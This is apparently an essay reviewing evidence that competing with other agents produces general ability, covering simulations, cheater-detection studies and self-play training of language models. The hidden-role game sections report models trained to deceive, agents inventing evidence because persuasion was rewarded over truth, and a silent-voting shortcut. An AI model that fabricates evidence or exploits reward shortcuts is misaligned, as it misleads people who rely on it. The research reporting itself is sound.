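In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson tested whether social dilemmas would favour larger brains if each brain could grow or shrink. Each simulated individual had a neural network that received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. The network could have up to ten computing nodes, each of which could have a memory node that stored its previous state. An individual with no computing nodes either always cooperated or always defected.

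In every generation, each of 50 individuals played repeated games against all the others. An individual's chance of reproducing depended on its average payoff, minus a penalty for the size of its network. Offspring could gain or lose nodes by mutation. The researchers ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each of two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator still does better than if nobody cooperated, like a driver who clears a blocked road while another driver watches.

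Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. Some networks evolved to retaliate only after two or more defections, or to give up on opponents that always defected. Others cooperated at first and then switched to defection. No single strategy drove the growth in network size. As strategies became more complex, individuals benefited from being complex enough to outwit them. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, having more tit-for-tat players strengthened selection for larger networks only if at least half of all moves were cooperative.

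The arms race also undermined itself. When cooperation became common, there were few cheats to guard against, so individuals that always cooperated could spread. Defectors could then exploit them, and the cycle began again. As networks grew, average cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma and rose only very slightly in the snowdrift game.

This is good evidence that dealing with cheats can favour more memory and computation, even when they otherwise reduce fitness. But McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes, which reflects how complex an individual's behaviour could be, not how sensible it was. Each population played only one game with two possible moves, and they did not test whether the larger networks were better at anything else. They also suggest that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can cooperate unconditionally.

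### A specialised skill or a general one?

Premise 4 requires the abilities agents learn from one another to be useful elsewhere. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long argued that people catch cheats with a mental system that evolved for that purpose. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) note that an organism with "a powerful, general intelligence" would not need such a system. They argue that if people have one anyway, any general intelligence people have must be relatively weak.

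Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose somebody claims that if a person is a biologist, they enjoy camping. Each of four cards has a person's job on one side and whether they enjoy camping on the other. The visible sides read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". Only a biologist who doesn't enjoy camping would disprove the claim, so testing it requires turning over just the first and last cards.

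*Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that only 5–30% of people solve puzzles of this kind. But 65–80% solve them when the rule sets a condition for receiving a benefit and breaking it means cheating. They do equally well with strange rules, such as one that offers cassava root in return for getting a facial tattoo.

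In one experiment, the rule was that students assigned to an excellent school had to live in the city that paid for it. Participants had to check whether the volunteers who processed the students' documents had made mistakes or cheated.

| What participants heard about the volunteers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| They were mothers handling their own children's documents, and might have cheated | 68% |
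| They were angry with their supervisor and wanted to cause chaos | 45% |
| They were absent-minded and might have made mistakes | 27% |

The rule and the correct cards were the same each time. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that people have a system for detecting cheaters that responds much less to rule-breaking in general.

Sperber and Girotto had argued earlier that people turn over the cards that the wording and context make seem relevant. They describe a version in which a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. This version involves no exchange or cheating, yet 70% of participants chose the right cards, because the boast made them think of unemployed people.

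They also tested a trade in which islanders gave tourists bracelets in return for tomato sauce. When they asked only whether the traders had followed the rule, none of 30 participants chose the two cards that could reveal a cheat. When they also asked whether the islanders had cheated any tourists, 57% chose them. They concluded that the hypothesis of a specialised system "has not been tested yet".

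The school experiment doesn't fully settle this, because a story about scheming mothers may also make violations seem more relevant. Cosmides and colleagues reply that violations should seem most relevant when people cheat despite precautions against it. In a further experiment, participants did worse when there were precautions (46% correct) than when there were none (64%).

In *Evolutionary psychology*, Buller (2005) argues instead that a rule about what people must do has a different logical form from a factual claim, so people using general logic should treat the two differently. He adds that 69–90% of people choose correctly when a factual claim concerns a practical connection, such as that between snow and a cancelled flight. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *What about David Buller’s book, Adapting Minds?* replies that he ignored 15 years of evidence against his explanation.

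*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the content of a puzzle affects language models' reasoning, as it does people's. Nobody built a cheater detector into these models. They may have picked up the effect from human writing, but it still suggests that a general learning process can produce uneven abilities without a separate system for each.

If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a long history of dealing with cheats gave people a narrow skill, which counts against premise 4. If their critics are right, people catch cheats with abilities they also use for other things. This fits premise 4 better, but it doesn't show that these abilities evolved because of cheats.

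### Games with a hidden traitor

Betrayal becomes harder to detect when agents can talk. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret, so any player can break a promise. Meta's 2022 program Cicero played the game in natural language. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explains that Cicero needed many human examples, and that reinforcement learning trained its choice of moves but did not directly control its messages. Cicero therefore gives little evidence about whether the risk of betrayal can teach agents to communicate.

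Hidden-role games test this more directly. A few players secretly work against the rest, who have to identify them. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Agenda*, trained five agents to play such a game without language. Four crewmates collected fuel for their ship while one impostor tried to freeze them. The agents periodically voted on whom to remove, and could change their votes as they saw how others voted.

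The researchers gave the agents extra help during training. Each agent's network had to predict everyone's role from its memory, and the program corrected its answers. The part of the network that estimated future reward also received everyone's role as input, but the part that chose actions did not.

| How the game usually ended after training | Runs with extra help | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
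| The impostor froze the crewmates | 5 | 10 |
| The crewmates voted out the impostor | 3 | 0 |
| The crewmates collected enough fuel | 2 | 0 |

In the runs that crewmates came to dominate, they learned early to identify the impostor. Some crewmates also worked in pairs and tended to vote the same way. But in each run, one side soon won so efficiently that the other received too little signal to learn a counter-strategy. If one side gets too far ahead, an arms race between detectors and deceivers can therefore end soon after it begins.

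### Learning to listen and speak

Sarkar and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Among Us, with four crewmates and an impostor that tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss who the killer is and then vote. All players were copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers trained without data from human games.

The training split communication into two skills, listening and speaking. To teach listening, the program queried each crewmate's vote before the discussion and after every message. The loss was −log of the probability that the crewmate gave to the true impostor. To teach speaking, the program rewarded a crewmate for how much its message raised the sum of these probabilities across all living crewmates. For example, a message that raised three crewmates' probabilities from 0.25 to 0.5 each earned the speaker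 0.75.

Before training, crewmates won less than 20% of games. Training them only to win games and complete tasks helped, but they voted roughly at random. Even crewmates that could identify the impostor at the start soon lost this ability. Adding the listening task greatly improved their results, and adding the speaking reward improved them a little more. Crewmates trained with both additions won about twice as often as those trained without either.

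The crewmates also found a way to win without detecting lies. In some runs, they all learned to stay silent during discussions and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This won nearly every game until the impostor adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others could not rely on a private convention.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) found, in tests on six hidden-role games, that rewarding language models only for winning did not reliably teach them to play well. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, one model's average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. One difficulty is that a player may reason well and still lose because of another player's mistake.

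In the game Avalon, the Assassin role improved steadily, while the three other roles the researchers tested did not. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying a player called Merlin, so its reward depends largely on one correct inference. The Assassin also learned to say very little during the game.

Models improved much more consistently when Zhang and colleagues rewarded them directly for identifying hidden roles. One model's score for naming the werewolves after three days of a game rose from about 0.34 to 0.75, and its score after one day rose from 0.42 to 0.53. It had therefore become better at using evidence that built up over time, which is a more general skill than recognising a single giveaway.

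### Whether detectors or deceivers gain more

The same games train agents to deceive. Sarkar and colleagues rewarded impostors for messages that made crewmates suspect them less. Impostors learned to talk like crewmates and accuse somebody else, and crewmates that had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After the two sides had trained against each other for a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

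This is close to a draw, but the balance depends partly on the rules. Crewmates win more often when there are more of them and less often when they have more tasks. Crewmates also became less honest. They often made up evidence to get others to vote out the real impostor, because their reward depended on whether a message changed minds, not on whether it was true.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to identify werewolves and, in separate experiments, to protect them. Models became 9 to 21 percentage points better at identifying werewolves. Those trained to protect a werewolf learned to turn votes against a player of their choice, and their success rate rose by between 2.1% and 28.7%. The werewolf's side won more often with all five models, though by only a few points with three of them. Detection improved more evenly, but the two measures are too different to show which skill improved more.

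In their full games, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play all the villagers, rewarding it for identifying werewolves and influencing votes. It won 72–96% of games against nine models playing the werewolves, none of which they had trained to deceive it. This suggests that its skills were not specific to one opponent, but it does not show whether detectors can keep up with liars that are also learning. The villagers were all copies of one model, so they may also have learned to recognise one another's style, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates recognised one another by their silence.

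Honest players also have to detect a traitor before persuading others to act. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models on the villagers' side to plan how to influence the other players. One model's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, but rose to 34% when they also prompted it to work out everyone's role. A traitor already knows whom to protect, and can tell from the vote whether its lies have worked.

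Detectors find it harder to learn from experience, because they need to find out afterwards whether their guesses were right. In all three projects, they learned most reliably when the program used the true roles to correct or reward their guesses. A forager would notice if a partner failed to bring promised fruit, but it might never discover who had emptied a shared patch while it was away. Reward from food would therefore teach it to detect some kinds of betrayal much better than others.

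## Whether the skills carry over to other tasks

According to premise 5, agents trained among others will do better than equally trained solitary agents on tasks that contain no other agents, such as finding a way through a maze or solving an equation. A test that included other agents would not show whether this is true, because an agent could pass it using social skills alone, such as outwitting its neighbours.

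Suppose an agent scores 30 on tasks outside its training before it trains alongside other agents, and 45 afterward. If an agent that trained alone for as long in an equally varied world would have scored 43, the other agents account for only 2 of the 15 points gained. Most researchers report the gain from training but not the advantage over an agent trained alone. The hide-and-seek tests, for example, had no comparison group that had practised many varied tasks alone.

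### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar worlds

DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a group of agents in a small shared world, then put some of them in the same world with agents they did not train with. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, for instance, an agent might be placed with partners that always clean or with partners that leave the work to others. The first release had more than 80 of these test situations and the second more than 250. The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in the agents' training scores.

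Testing agents with unfamiliar partners is a good way to find out whether they have merely memorised their training partners' habits. But the physical world stays the same between training and testing, and every test includes other agents, so an agent could score perfectly and still be very bad at any task it had to do alone.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) is a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates varied landscapes, objects and goals, such as standing near a purple sphere or keeping out of a rival's sight. Some tasks have one player, and others have several whose goals may agree or conflict. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from some 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents made progress on nearly all the tasks DeepMind had held back for testing. After half an hour of further training, they also learned some difficult new tasks that networks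 starting from scratch could not.

Reinforcement learning in XLand produced broadly capable agents without any human text or recordings. But the agents practised alone as well as with others, and the program kept choosing tasks of a suitable difficulty for them, so either the solo practice or the choice of tasks could explain their breadth of ability. To find out what the other players contributed, DeepMind would have needed to train a second population in which every agent always practised alone, with the same variety of landscapes and goals and the same amount of practice.

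### Language models that play simple games

Language models make the test easier to run, because the same model can play a game and then answer a maths question. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models by self-play in three zero-sum games. These were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with only three cards, one for each of the two players) and Simple Negotiation, where two players trade resources that they value differently. On each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. Its only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

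The same network plays both sides, but one side may have an advantage. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. Its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. If the program compared both players' rewards with a common average of 0, it would treat the advantage of moving first as the result of better moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each role in each game. A win counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first player and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for the second. After each game, the average moves 5% of the way towards the new result.

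When Liu and colleagues removed these separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy in maths fell from 35% to 12%.

Game training with the averages improved the models' results on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The table shows the mean scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, after different kinds of training.

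| Training | Mean score on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a frozen Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a frozen Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating expert games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Self-play in Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Imitating expert games of all three kinds | 39.7 |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems, no games | 46.0 |
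| Maths problems first, then self-play | 48.1 |

The expert games were 25,000 wins by Qwen3-32B, a larger model, playing against itself. Roughly doubling their number did not raise the score. Self-play therefore taught the smaller model something it did not learn from the expert games. Three repeats with different random seeds gave similar averages, within about half a point of one another.

Kuhn poker alone produced nearly all the improvement. The game has only 12 different situations where a player must make a decision, and game theorists have long known its equilibria. It is too small to supply a long series of new strategies and counter-strategies, so the improvement probably came from something else.

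### Frozen opponents

The two runs against frozen opponents are the most direct evidence on whether the opponent has to learn. Both left the model slightly worse than before training, while self-play in the same game added more than 9 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to self-play's automatic curriculum. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% early in training to 62.5% near the end, which they interpret as the model exploiting a fixed style of play. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%.

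This is the best evidence so far that training against a learning opponent helps with tasks that have no opponent, but the frozen opponents also differed in strength from a copy of the model. A model that wins 0% of its games has almost nothing to learn from. That win rate is also odd in a card game, because even a poor player is sometimes dealt the best card. At the start of self-play, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, while a legal game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many early games must have ended because a player made an invalid move.

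Self-play handles this problem well. If both players often make invalid moves, the one that makes a valid move has a good chance of winning, so the model quickly learns to make valid moves. Against Gemini, it would probably lose whether or not its moves were valid. A frozen opponent as weak as the model might have been just as useful at this stage, but the comparison did not include one.

Training against Gemini also reduced the model's score on AMC, a school maths competition, from 42.4 to 29.8. A lack of anything new to learn would not have lowered the score, so something else in these runs must have damaged the model's existing skills.

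### Cooperative games and a judge of reasoning

Two later projects changed what the games rewarded. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added cooperation in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and must help each other with hints. The skills carried over to harder games of the same kinds. Results improved by 28.7% in a larger poker game and by 22.9% in a larger version of Hanabi.

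The gains were much smaller when the model worked alone on seven tests of maths and general knowledge, where its mean score rose from 60.7 to 62.8. A model trained with SPIRAL's purely competitive method scored 63.8 in the same comparison, so adding cooperation brought no visible advantage.

About 85% of the gain came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice arithmetic questions, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The untrained model scored 80.7 on the same test when several copies debated the answers, so it could evidently do most of the arithmetic already. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 39.4 to 34.9 after training.

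Yuan and colleagues put more weight on tests in which several copies of the model worked together. Their training raised scores on these tests by 3.5 points on average, and by up to 10 points, or three more correct answers, on AIME, a maths competition with 30 questions. Models trained on competitive games did best in a system based on debate, while the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, did best in one based on cooperation. This looks more like skill at particular kinds of teamwork than general ability.

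Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, started from a weakness of rewarding only wins. A model may win at poker because it has worked out the expected value of each option or because it has noticed that kings usually beat queens, and both get the same reward. Stratagem has GPT-4 read the reasoning and adjust the reward:

adjusted advantage = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A is how much better the result was than average for that role. φ measures how abstract the reasoning is, from 0 to 1, and ψ measures whether it deepens and adapts during the game, from −1 to 1. If a win gives A = 0.8, a player whose reasoning is fairly abstract (φ = 0.5) and clearly develops (ψ = 1) gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A player that wins by a rule of thumb about kings (φ = 0, ψ = 0) gets 0.

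Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's code. On the eight tests that SPIRAL used, Qwen3-4B-Base's mean score rose from 33.1 to 37.5 with SPIRAL and to 43.3 with Stratagem. SPIRAL's gain was less than half that in the original paper, though the training hardware and test settings differed. Both methods also raised the model's score on a programming test by about 10 points, although the games involve no programming.

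Stratagem's 5.8-point gain over SPIRAL came from adding a judge, a larger model whose instructions describe reasoning that is useful in maths, such as listing cases and calculating expected values. Playing against an opponent gave the model an incentive to win, but the judge was needed to identify which ways of winning were worth keeping.

### Where GameSmith's gain comes from

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparisons. To get many more games than SPIRAL's three, they had a language model write 26 new ones by filling in parts of fixed templates, which prevented it from tampering with the scoring. A second model independently programmed each game from the same written rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two programs gave different results. Together with SPIRAL's games, this made 29 families, which they expanded into 336 variants with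 different rules, board sizes or notation.

The training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, a smaller model learned to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning and moves from records of games Qwen3-32B had played against itself. The smaller model had no opponent until the second stage, when it trained by self-play.

Other copies of the small model imitated the same teacher using the same amount of text but different material. One group learned from the teacher's play in SPIRAL's three games, and another from its correct solutions to non-game problems, including logic puzzles, questions about spatial layouts and competition maths. The scores are means over 13 tests.

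| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game solutions | After imitating GameSmith games | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17 of them from training on a teacher's game material before self-play began. Training on the same teacher's non-game solutions instead gave a gain of 15.3 points, so using games added 1.7 points and self-play added another 2.4. Mistral-Nemo did better with the non-game material than with the games, even after self-play.

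Games still have some advantages as teaching material, even when the student has no opponent. After imitating the teacher's games, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the maths tests, compared with 40.6 after imitating the non-game solutions, even though 43% of those were competition maths. Li and colleagues suggest that the betting and trading games helped because players have to do sums to score their hands and goods. With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the variety from four families of games to 23 raised the mean score over all the tests from 59.1 to 63.5.

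How much self-play added depended heavily on the method for judging results. With SPIRAL's separate running averages, the 4B model gained only 0.2 points from self-play on the new games, and Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4 got slightly worse. When there are hundreds of variants, each average rests on a few games and goes out of date as the model improves. GameSmith's method, CRAB, instead combines two estimates of the expected result:

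baseline = (n × y + 4 × m) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of other games of the same variant in the current batch, y is their average result for the same role, and m is a prediction based on earlier results from all the variants. If four other games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is (2 + 0.4) / 8 = 0.3. CRAB also adjusts for the strength of the player's position at each move. Playing against an opponent may therefore provide a signal that a training method fails to use, and better methods could make self-play look more useful than it does in the table.

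Training on more games also kept draws from becoming more common. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of matches that ended in a draw rose from 7% to 25% as Qwen3-4B-Base trained. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and once every match is a draw, wins and losses no longer provide a training signal. On the larger collection, draws became slightly less common over time with CRAB.

Even the 2.4 points may not all be due to the opponent. The experiment didn't include further reinforcement learning on problems without an opponent, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself. The comparison also slightly favours self-play, because its scores come from selected points in training while the distilled models' scores come from the end. But selection can't fully explain the result for Qwen3-4B-Base, which with CRAB scored above its starting point every time the researchers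 tested it.

Self-play might improve the best models further, but distillation can't, because a student can learn from a larger model only what that model can already do. However, the self-play gains in these experiments left the models far below the strongest ones of the time. The order of training also affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each method. SPIRAL's self-play added 10.5 points when it came first, but only 1.9 on GameSmith's tests when it followed distillation on the same games, so models seem to learn much the same thing from both.

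### What the model could already do

One candidate for that common lesson is how to make better use of what the model learned from human text. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts must have most of the knowledge it needs, and training may only make it succeed more often. Researchers look for this by giving a model several attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, called pass@k, is

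1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts at each, it has a 97% chance of solving each problem at least once. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 97% to 50% with 32. Its score on an ordinary test, which allows one attempt per problem, would more than quadruple even though it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

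In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a model trained by setting programming problems and solving them itself, with the original model it was trained from. The self-play model did better when given few attempts at each problem, and the original model did better when given many. The original model's advantage was not statistically significant, so the training may have left the range of solvable problems about the same. They conclude that self-play remains bounded by what the original model can do.

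They also give a formal argument that self-play cannot make a model produce solutions to which the original gave no probability. This rules out less than it may appear to, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The practical question is whether training can find solutions that the original model would almost never write. The experiment covered only two small models and one system with no opponent to outwit, so it is only suggestive about SPIRAL, which it did not test.

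The model's final accuracy fell by 2% when they rewarded it for setting problems that it solved half the time. This result fits badly with the idea that evenly matched challenges drive learning.

SPIRAL's own results are consistent with self-play mostly bringing out knowledge a model already has. Three base models, which had learned mainly to continue text, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. Two models that had already been trained further to follow instructions or reason gained 2.0 and 1.4. The game results showed the same pattern. The model trained on all three games won an average of 59.5% of its matches against a Gemini model across six games. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without SPIRAL's training, while the base model won 18.7%.

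A base model may score poorly partly because it doesn't present its answers properly. A grading program looks for the answer in a particular place, so a model that works out the right number but never marks it as its answer gets no credit. The big jump on AQUA in MARSHAL could come mostly from learning to present answers properly.

GameSmith tested this idea by having the student imitate the teacher's moves with the reasoning deleted. The student learned to put its answer in the right place, but its mean score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. It had also learned to answer without reasoning first, and the three larger models often put their answers to exam questions in square brackets, as if they were moves in a game. Learning where to put the answer was therefore not enough to raise the score. But the test can't show how much of the gain came from learning to reason first and then mark the answer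 clearly, because it removed both the reasoning itself and the habit of reasoning.

SPIRAL offers some evidence that the gains from self-play don't come only from learning the answer format. On two of its eight tests, the untrained model's prompt included worked examples that showed it how to answer. The self-play model was given no examples but scored about 10 points higher on both.

### Games without an opponent

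If opponents cause the transfer, games without them should produce less of it. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on two simple games. In Rotation, the model receives two views of a 3D object and must determine whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In Snake, it receives a board with two snakes and must identify the best and worst next moves for one of them.

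Rotation has no rival, and the rival in Snake was not learning to beat the model during training, since the positions came from games that a separate program had recorded. If SPIRAL's account of automatic curricula is right, neither game should have taught the model much that it could use on other tasks.

A model trained on the games Snake and Rotation improved on maths questions with diagrams and on questions from a range of academic subjects. Its average gain over three maths tests was larger than that of a model trained directly on maths problems. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and Rotation with questions about angles and lengths, so the model seems to have learned something from the content of each game. Training on both games worked better than training on either alone.

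The model also did better at some Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, although 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pacman, and it did worse at Breakout.

However, Xie and colleagues included advice in the prompts, written by GPT-4o, on how to think, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Practising these calculations may have improved the model's maths whatever the game was. The experiment shows that transfer does not require a learning opponent, but it can't show how much a model would learn from a game without such advice.

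In SPIRAL, reinforcement learning on maths problems, with no opponent, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play did. The maths training had an advantage because most of the tests were on maths, and it needed problems with known answers, which self-play does not. Self-play still added something, raising the score by another 2.1 points when used after the maths training.

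Systems in which a model sets its own problems do about as well as SPIRAL. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. The untrained model had an overall average of 27.1, which rose to 34.2 with SPIRAL, 33.6 with the Absolute Zero Reasoner and 34.6 with R-Zero. The solver doesn't have to predict what the problem-setter will do, bargain with it or decide whether to trust it, so this training doesn't require the social skills in premise 4, even though a problem-setter that adapts to the solver is arguably another agent.

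R-Diverse itself scored highest in the comparison, at 36.7. It penalises the problem-setter for repeating earlier problems, and it compares the steps needed to solve them rather than their wording, because a setter can easily reword a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels. As in GameSmith, making the tasks more varied helped about as much as adding an opponent.

### The missing experiment

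A direct test would start several groups from the same model and give them the same amount of training, varying only what they practise on.

| Group | Practice |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Games against a copy that is also learning |
| Recorded opponents | The same games against opponents saved during another group's self-play, in their original order |
| Puzzles | Positions from those games, with a reward for finding the best move |
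| Other problems | Reasoning problems of similar difficulty that do not come from games |
| Format practice | Very easy questions that require written reasoning and a clearly marked answer |

The recorded opponents would get stronger at about the right pace, but they would not react to the agent playing them. If self-play produced better results than recorded opponents, the difference would come from the opponent adapting. If training against recorded opponents did better than the puzzles, the difference would come from facing an opponent at all. The format group would show how much of any improvement the model could get without learning anything difficult.

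The final tests should contain no other agents. The researchers should report pass@k for small and large *k*, to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. They should also decide in advance which training checkpoint to test.

Running each of the five groups three times would take about 3,000 processor-hours, based on SPIRAL's runs with the 4B model, which each took eight processors about 25 hours (200 processor-hours). That is less than the roughly 14,000 the *GameSmith* study used. SPIRAL's scores varied by only about half a point between repeats, so three runs per group should be enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

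It would still leave out scarcity, which plays almost no part in these games. Players in Simple Negotiation trade a limited stock of goods, but nobody can use up a supply that others depend on. Testing the full argument requires agents that start without any training on human text and forage in a shared world.

Making food equally scarce for solitary foragers is difficult, because an agent moved to a world of its own has more food as well as less company. To correct for this, researchers could record when and where neighbours took food in one run, then make food disappear at the same times and places in a single-agent world. The lone agent would face the same shortages with nobody to predict, threaten or help. The researchers could repeat both versions with plentiful food, then give all the agents the same unfamiliar mazes and tools and measure how quickly each learned to solve the mazes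 and use the tools.

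## Whether general ability needs other agents

The foraging experiment would show whether other agents help produce general ability, but developers have already built systems with broad ability another way. The most capable AI systems of 2026 learned mainly by predicting human text and working on tasks whose results a program can check.

### Text prediction and checkable tasks

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It gets feedback on every prediction, as an agent does when it learns to predict its partner's moves. This is far more feedback than it would get from a game that rewards only winning.

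Developers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as maths and programming. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model earns reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, neither of which requires an opponent.

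OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The summary lists data from the web, business partners, users of OpenAI's products, paid professionals and other AI models, but not from simulated populations. Anthropic gives a similar account of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which trained on internet text, other datasets and synthetic data before further training shaped their behaviour. Neither company publishes everything it does during reinforcement learning, so both may use some self-play, but neither credits a population of agents for its models' broad abilities.

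Astra's abilities are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra also solved about 98% of a set of extremely hard maths problems and scored highest in OpenAI's comparisons of computer use, but it scored only 41.4% on a test of automating office work.

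This is close to the result predicted in premise 5, and it came from training that does not depend on scarcity or on rivals that keep learning. Astra's success shows that developers who have human text can make substantial progress toward general ability without a population of agents, but it doesn't show that a population would fail to produce that ability.

### Are suitable environments rare?

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Ngo contrasted two hypotheses about how much the training environment matters for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, ordinary training leads to general intelligence in many environments. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, it does so in few environments, and learners in the rest get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo thought certain special features of an environment might make general intelligence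 reachable, including other agents, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback.

Ngo was uncertain but took hard paths seriously, partly because chess, Go and StarCraft had each turned out to need less general intelligence than people expected. He argued that human evolution is not strong evidence for easy paths, even though nobody designed our ancestors' surroundings to make them intelligent, because only intelligent beings can ask the question. Even if only one planet in a billion produced such beings, all of them would live on a planet that had.

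He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, with no added weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expected most species to get better at what they already do without reaching advanced mathematics. They might be too solitary to need language, for example, or lack limbs suited to using tools.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that environments were not what held AI back. He argued that nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers who struggled with a set of 57 Atari games did not need hundreds more. He added that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had not gone through all its training text even once. Ngo answered that AI systems could still have plenty to learn from existing environments, even if those environments would not lead to general intelligence. He asked whether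 researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on.

Developments over the next six years mostly supported Gwern's view. Web text was already available in 2020, and bigger models and better methods got far more out of it. Ngo soon agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

But Ngo also found it plausible that predicting text would not be enough to produce good reasoning, and developers did add a second kind of training. They now put effort into building tasks, too. OpenAI, for example, worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents their work, and trained Astra specifically for professional environments. As Ngo expected, the choice of what to train on mattered, but the useful additions were tasks with clear results, which did not have to include rival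 agents.

### Human text as a record of social life

Defenders of the social route can reply that language models did learn from a population, the human one. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call every parameter of a language model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) similarly treats novels as samples of the interesting things that can happen in human society.

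This argument has some merit. To predict the next line of a quarrel, a model has to keep track of what each person wants, knows and suspects. People learned to do this by living together, and a model can learn it from what they wrote without repeating the process. Learning from text also avoids a problem agents face when they invent a language, which is that speaking is useless until another agent listens. One reader made this point in reply to Ngo, who accepted it and edited his post.

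If human text already contains the lessons of social life, developers have less reason to train agents in simulated societies. But much of the text used to train language models is technical. OpenAI lists source code, patents and scientific papers among its sources, and it is unclear whether the social content is what makes models general. A developer could test this by training one model on technical text alone and another on the same amount of text full of conversation and stories, then comparing them on unfamiliar problems.

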